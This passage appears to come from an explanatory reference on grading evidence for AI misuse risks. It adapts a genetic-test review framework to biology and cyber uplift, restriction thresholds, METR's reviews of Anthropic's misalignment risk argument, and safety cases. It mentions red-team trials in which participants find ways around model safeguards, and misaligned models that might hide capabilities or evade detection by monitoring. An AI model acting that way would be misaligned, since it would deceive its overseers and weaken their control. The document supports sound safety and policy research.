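Participants should have weeks rather than hours and a reward for success, so that the trial reflects an attacker's persistence. The developer should be able to close their accounts, so that the trial also reflects its monitoring. Researchers should tell the developer about any way participants find around the safeguards, and publish only how often participants succeeded. They should also have security workers and biologists do their ordinary tasks with and without the safeguards, to measure how much legitimate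 work is lost.

Help for defenders is easier to test in the real world. A programme like Glasswing can't check all important software at once, so it could choose the order by lottery. Researchers would compare the projects it checked first with those still waiting, looking at how many flaws attackers exploited, how long fixes took to reach users, and how much damage the attacks did. After six months the remaining projects would get the same help, so no project would permanently miss out because of the trial.

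Projects that share code would have to enter the lottery together, because a fix in one can protect the others. Successful attacks on any single project are rare, so the trial might need hundreds of projects. But the trial would measure attacks on real users, and it could show whether the flaws defenders fix are the ones attackers would have used.

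## Grading the links and deciding when some are missing

Until someone runs trials like these, developers and governments have to decide with parts of the chain untested. The EGAPP panel had the same problem with most of the genetic tests it reviewed. It graded the evidence for each link separately, and then judged how certain it was that patients would benefit overall.

The panel first ranked types of study from level 1, the best, to level 4. For clinical utility, level 1 is an analysis that combines several randomised trials, and level 2 is a single randomised trial. Level 3 includes studies that compare groups without randomisation. Level 4 includes expert opinion, reports on a series of patients, and data from the test's manufacturer. Reviewers also rated each study as good, fair or marginal. Teutsch and colleagues say they avoided the word "poor" because researchers may have done a study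 well but designed it to answer a different question. In this sense the Virology Capabilities Test is marginal evidence on whether a beginner can make a virus, however carefully SecureBio chose the questions.

The panel then gave all the evidence for a link one of three grades. The examples here are Teutsch and colleagues' criteria for clinical utility:

| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
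| Convincing | The result is probably real | At least one large randomised trial in representative patients |
| Adequate | Flaws in the studies may have influenced the result | A controlled trial without randomisation |
| Inadequate | Flaws in the studies are a likelier explanation than a real effect | A single study that followed patients without a trial, or expert opinion |

Next, the panel judged how certain it was of the net benefit. Certainty was high if future studies were unlikely to change the conclusion, moderate if they might, and low if they probably would. When certainty was high or moderate, the panel normally recommended a test with even a small net benefit and recommended against one with none. When certainty was low, it called the evidence insufficient.

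It could also say which way insufficient evidence leaned. "Encouraging" meant that further studies would probably meet the standard, for example because trials had already shown a benefit for some patients. "Neutral" meant that nobody could predict the outcome. "Discouraging" meant that doctors should not use a test yet, as with the antidepressant tests.

Such verdicts are common in medicine. The CDC sorts genetic tests into three tiers, and according to *Pharmacogenetic approaches in the treatment of alcohol use disorders*, the vast majority of tests for choosing drugs belong in the middle one. There is promising evidence that these tests predict something, but not enough to recommend for or against using them.

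### Why a strong link can't repair a weak one

Suppose a developer is 90% sure that its model can help with an attack. If the model can help, the developer is 30% sure that this help would increase harm. If it would, the developer is 30% sure that a planned safeguard would reduce the harm. The chance that all three links hold is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 8.1%.

A better benchmark might raise the first figure to 99%, but this would raise the total only to 8.9%. Research that raised the second figure to 60% would double the total to 16.2%. The developer learns much more from studying the weak link, although the benchmark is probably easier to run. (The 8.1% is the chance that the whole argument for the safeguard is right. The chance that the model adds to harm at all is 0.9 × 0.3, or 27%.)

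Evidence for a later link in the chain can sometimes support an earlier one. If investigators documented novices using an AI agent to break into companies, nobody would need another test on a practice network to show that the agent could do it. Such tests can't measure how many novices will try, though.

### Two claims, graded

The table below grades two claims as of December 2026. The biology claim is that AI models help people without laboratory experience make a dangerous virus, that this makes an outbreak more likely, and that restricting the models reduces the risk. The cyber claim is that AI agents can carry out attacks for people without hacking skills, that this increases the damage from cyberattacks, and that restricting the agents reduces that damage.

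The grades are this reference's own judgement. EGAPP designed its criteria for genetic tests, and someone else could reasonably apply them to AI differently.

| | Novices in a biology laboratory | AI agents attacking for novices |
|---|---|---|
| First link: score to capability | Inadequate. The one large laboratory trial used models from mid-2025 and could not rule out a doubling of success. | Adequate. Agents solved every challenge in RAND's retest, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs on AISI's hardest network, but no human defenders were present. |
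| Second link: capability to harm | Inadequate. Investigators have not traced any outbreak to AI, and the middle half of forecasters' estimates differed by a factor of 200. | Inadequate. Reports of AI-assisted attacks have risen steeply, but nobody knows how many would have happened anyway, or how many of the attackers were novices. |
| Third link: response to reduced risk | Inadequate. Experts needed hours to get past one model's safeguards, but nobody has measured how many people give up or switch models. | Inadequate. Open-weight models are only months behind, and nobody has measured how many attackers switch to them. |
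| Certainty of net benefit | Low | Low |
| Verdict on restrictions | Insufficient (neutral) | Insufficient (encouraging) |

The first biology grade would be higher if the claim were about older models. Active Site's trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not make novices five times as likely to succeed, but it is much weaker evidence about current models.

The answer may have changed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an October statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials" and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. EGAPP ranks a manufacturer's own data at level 4, so this statement can't raise the grade by itself, but a published trial in which novices did laboratory work with a 2026 model could.

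The cyber grade is "adequate", which EGAPP gives to good studies that agree with one another but don't generalise. A network without human defenders doesn't represent a large company's network. If the claim covered only small, weakly defended networks, "convincing" would be a fair grade even though no novices took part in the retest, because the agents needed so little from the user.

Testing a working safeguard also does not show whether the developer keeps it running. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's document of that name, describes an eleven-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. After belatedly finding the gap, the company took a less favourable view of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

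The verdicts on cyber and biology differ because researchers could improve the cyber evidence fairly soon, by counting break-ins, comparing organisations and testing whether blocked users switch models. For biology, they can retest the first link, but neither a trial nor a few years without an attack can settle the second. Restrictions on biology may still be sensible, depending on how much harm a mistake would do.

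### An outside review of a developer's argument

EGAPP's panel was independent of the companies that sold the tests. The nearest equivalent for AI is an outside organisation that examines a developer's argument, as METR has done for Anthropic.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Misalignment is a different danger from misuse, but the argument about it also depends on a chain of evidence, which Anthropic sets out as eight numbered claims. One is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that they are very unlikely to be severely misaligned in all settings without Anthropic having detected it. Others deal with whether safeguards would prevent a catastrophe and whether Anthropic has considered enough ways for one to happen.

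Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

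METR agreed with Anthropic, but the most useful part of its review is the reason it agreed. If the risk is low because the models are not capable enough, the conclusion holds only until a more capable model arrives. The argument would then get weaker even if Anthropic left its safeguards unchanged.

METR had made a similar distinction before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It agreed with the conclusion but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Later evidence persuaded METR, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. It thought Anthropic's internal survey on how people used the model was too small and its questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

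Reviewers vary in how much they can see and how much they can publish. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted passages, but it did neither. METR had much more access for two documents it published in November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

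In the second document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

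Better access therefore made METR's opinion better informed but harder for the public to check. Checking matters here because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer with the same access could interpret the evidence independently, and the evidence would not have to be made public.

### The dispute over acting early

Nobody in the debate over AI policy is against evidence. People disagree about what governments should do before they have it.

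One side wants evidence of added risk before governments impose burdensome rules. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argue that the relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk that open-weight models add to what people can already do with existing technology. They found that research had not yet measured it well. A rule based on a model's total ability to answer dangerous questions could hinder scientists while denying attackers only information they could find with a search engine.

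Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025) continue this line of argument in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, but they want policy to produce evidence as well as follow it. Their proposals include testing before release, more disclosure by companies, monitoring for harm after release, and legal protection for outside researchers.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that if regulators demand too much evidence before they act, they will systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues propose 15 regulatory goals that would help governments find and study the risks of AI.

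The historical comparison is only partly persuasive. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence, so their case doesn't tell us much about how to act on weak evidence. The argument about incentives is more persuasive. If a government needs proof before it can regulate a company, and only the company can produce that proof, the company is better off not looking for it.

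Each side can also point to a trial from the past year. Forecasters expected AI to help the novices in Active Site's trial much more than it did, so a government that had acted on exam scores or expert opinion would have overestimated what novices could do with the models of the time. Waiting for RAND's hacking trial would have been a mistake, because AI agents could already solve the challenges by the time the results came out.

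Both 2025 papers recommend that governments make evidence easier to get, though their titles suggest less agreement. A rule that requires companies to report incidents or give outside testers access imposes a fairly small burden and helps fill in the missing links. Such a rule needs much less evidence to justify it than one that keeps people from using a model.

Some developers have acted on incomplete evidence. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Amodei counts Anthropic's biology safeguards among the measures that cost the company the most commercially.

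A finding of "insufficient evidence" can leave unstated who has to prove what. When EGAPP reached that finding for a genetic test, it usually implied that doctors should carry on without the test. For an AI model, the same insufficient evidence is a reason to release the model if the claim to be proved is that it is dangerous, and a reason to hold it back if the claim is that it is safe. Anyone who demands better evidence should therefore say what happens to the model in the meantime.

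### When to build safeguards and when to switch them on

In the post for METR on lessons from Active Site's trial, Righetti distinguishes when a company should start developing safeguards, so that they are ready in time, from when it needs to have them working reliably. The decision to start requires less evidence, because a company that builds a filter it doesn't need loses only the cost of building it.

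A simple calculation shows how the standard depends on the cost of each error. Let A be the loss if the company acts and the model turns out to be harmless, and W the loss if it waits and the model turns out to be dangerous. If the probability of danger is p, acting has an expected loss of (1 − p) × A and waiting has an expected loss of p × W. The two are equal when

p = A ÷ (A + W)

and above that probability the company should act.

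In this made-up example, a model is worth $10 million a month to legitimate users, whether or not it is dangerous. If it is dangerous, it also does $20 million of harm a month. A filter would prevent $15 million of that monthly harm and cost $3 million a month to run, so it would be worth $12 million a month if the model is dangerous. The company needs four months and $5 million to build the filter. A trial will show in six months whether the model is dangerous.

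| Decision | Loss from acting if the model is harmless (A) | Loss from waiting if the model is dangerous (W) | Act if the probability of danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the filter before the trial ends | $5 million | $48 million | 9% |
| Switch on a finished filter for a month | $3 million | $12 million | 20% |
| Hold back a closed model until the trial ends | $60 million | $60 million | 50% |
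| Hold back an open-weight model until the trial ends | $60 million | $240 million | 20% |

In the first row, a company that waits for the trial before it starts building must run a dangerous model without the filter for another four months, at $12 million a month. If the probability of danger is 15%, the company should build the filter but not switch it on yet.

The last two rows differ only in whether the company can correct a mistake. If it releases a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, the model does $10 million more harm than good each month until the trial ends and the company can add safeguards. If it publishes the weights, it can't take them back, and the example assumes that people keep using the model for two years, with the same net harm each month. The company therefore needs much stronger evidence of safety before it publishes the weights.

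Righetti's proposal for two trials a year depends on this kind of reversibility. It also fails if too much could go wrong between trials or the next trial is too far away.

Building a filter early can also make it cheaper to use. Righetti expects companies that deploy safeguards early to improve them through stress tests and customer complaints, so that the filters wrongly block fewer scientists. In the table, this would reduce the $3 million monthly cost and lower the threshold for switching on the filter. A company with a finished filter can also release the closed model with the filter on, as an alternative to the second-to-last row.

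Rules can also be hard to reverse, which is part of the dilemma Bengio and colleagues describe. A rule that expires after a year unless renewed has a lower A than a permanent one, so it needs less evidence.

For catastrophes, the threshold for acting becomes very low. If waiting could cost $10 billion and acting needlessly costs $60 million, the threshold is a 0.6% probability, and almost any plausible suspicion will justify action. Critics of early regulation can fairly object that anyone could defend almost any rule this way by imagining a big enough disaster.

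Part of the answer is that W includes only harm that the action would prevent. If attackers can switch to another model so easily that a restriction prevents only a tenth of the $10 billion in harm, W falls to $1 billion and the threshold rises to 5.7%. Evidence on the third link therefore affects how much evidence a developer needs on the other two. But with stakes this high, the threshold still depends heavily on a damage estimate that nobody can check.

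### Where the comparison with genetic tests breaks down

Doctors can still use what PREDICT-1 found in 2008 because a patient's genes stay the same, but AI models change within months. EGAPP did not accept general information about a technology in place of information about the specific test. A reviewer who applied this rule strictly to AI would usually have no trial of the model under review. Reviewers therefore have to extrapolate from trials of older models, so their grades need a date.

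The EGAPP panel judged certainty by asking whether future studies were likely to change a conclusion, usually because the existing studies were small or flawed. For AI, even a perfect trial of a model can become a poor guide to the risk when someone gives the model better tools.

People also change their behavior in response to tests and safeguards, which gene variants do not. Attackers look for ways around a filter, share what they find and move to other models. Drug testing in sport is a closer comparison in this respect, because even when a laboratory can detect a banned drug accurately, some athletes will switch to a different one. A safeguard that reduced misuse in a trial may therefore work less well after attackers have had a few months to study it.

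Rare outcomes are a problem in medicine too, but a smaller one. PREDICT-1 had enough reactions to show a clear effect. The EGAPP panel focused on tests that many people might use and left diagnostic tests for rare single-gene disorders to other bodies. Its grades work best when researchers can count cases of the outcome, which they can't do for an AI-assisted pandemic.

AI developers often write the tests for their own models, run them, interpret the results and decide what to publish. Medicine has this problem too, since a drug company paid for PREDICT-1, but blinding and an independent committee gave some protection. AI developers could use both safeguards. They could also register their main outcome in advance, as Active Site did.

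The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. A patient who takes abacavir may suffer the reaction but also gets the benefit of the drug, and can discuss both with a doctor. The victims of a cyberattack or an outbreak may never have used the model, and they had no say in whether the evidence was good enough.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after an explosion and fire on one of them, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator examines it. If AI developers had to do the same, they could not treat a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety.

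*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument a developer could make. The simplest is that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. If the model is able to, the developer can argue that control measures would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to. The fourth, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have proved credible. METR's agreement with Anthropic in October was based mostly on the first kind.

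*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer identifies the ways a model could add to the danger, chooses tasks to represent each one, tests the model on them and argues from its failures that the risk is acceptable. This is much like checking the first two links in order, but the aim is to show that the chain breaks.

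That argument has become hard to make for the best models, now that GPT-6.2 Astra can get through a whole simulated company network without help. Their developers have to rely more on safeguards, which means arguing from the third link, where the evidence is inadequate. A safety case makes this gap hard to overlook, but it can't supply the missing evidence.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* resembles a safety case in several ways. Its claims have numbered sub-claims, so a reviewer can identify which step is weak. It separates reversible from irreversible threats from the company's internal use of its models, and it lists ways the argument could be wrong.

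The main danger is that people who write a safety case know what conclusion they are supposed to reach. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The inquiry's report, *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009), found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious hazards. Those involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

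EGAPP's method offers some protection against this, because its reviewers started from a question, searched for all the relevant studies and graded them by criteria they had set beforehand. The two methods could work together, with a developer writing the safety case and an outside panel grading each claim as convincing, adequate or inadequate and setting a deadline for reviewing it again.

The panel would need access to confidential evidence and someone to act on its grades. EGAPP had no regulatory authority, and companies were still selling gene tests to guide antidepressant treatment years after EGAPP discouraged their use. A low grade for an AI developer's safety case would have as little effect unless the developer or a regulator had decided in advance how to respond to it.
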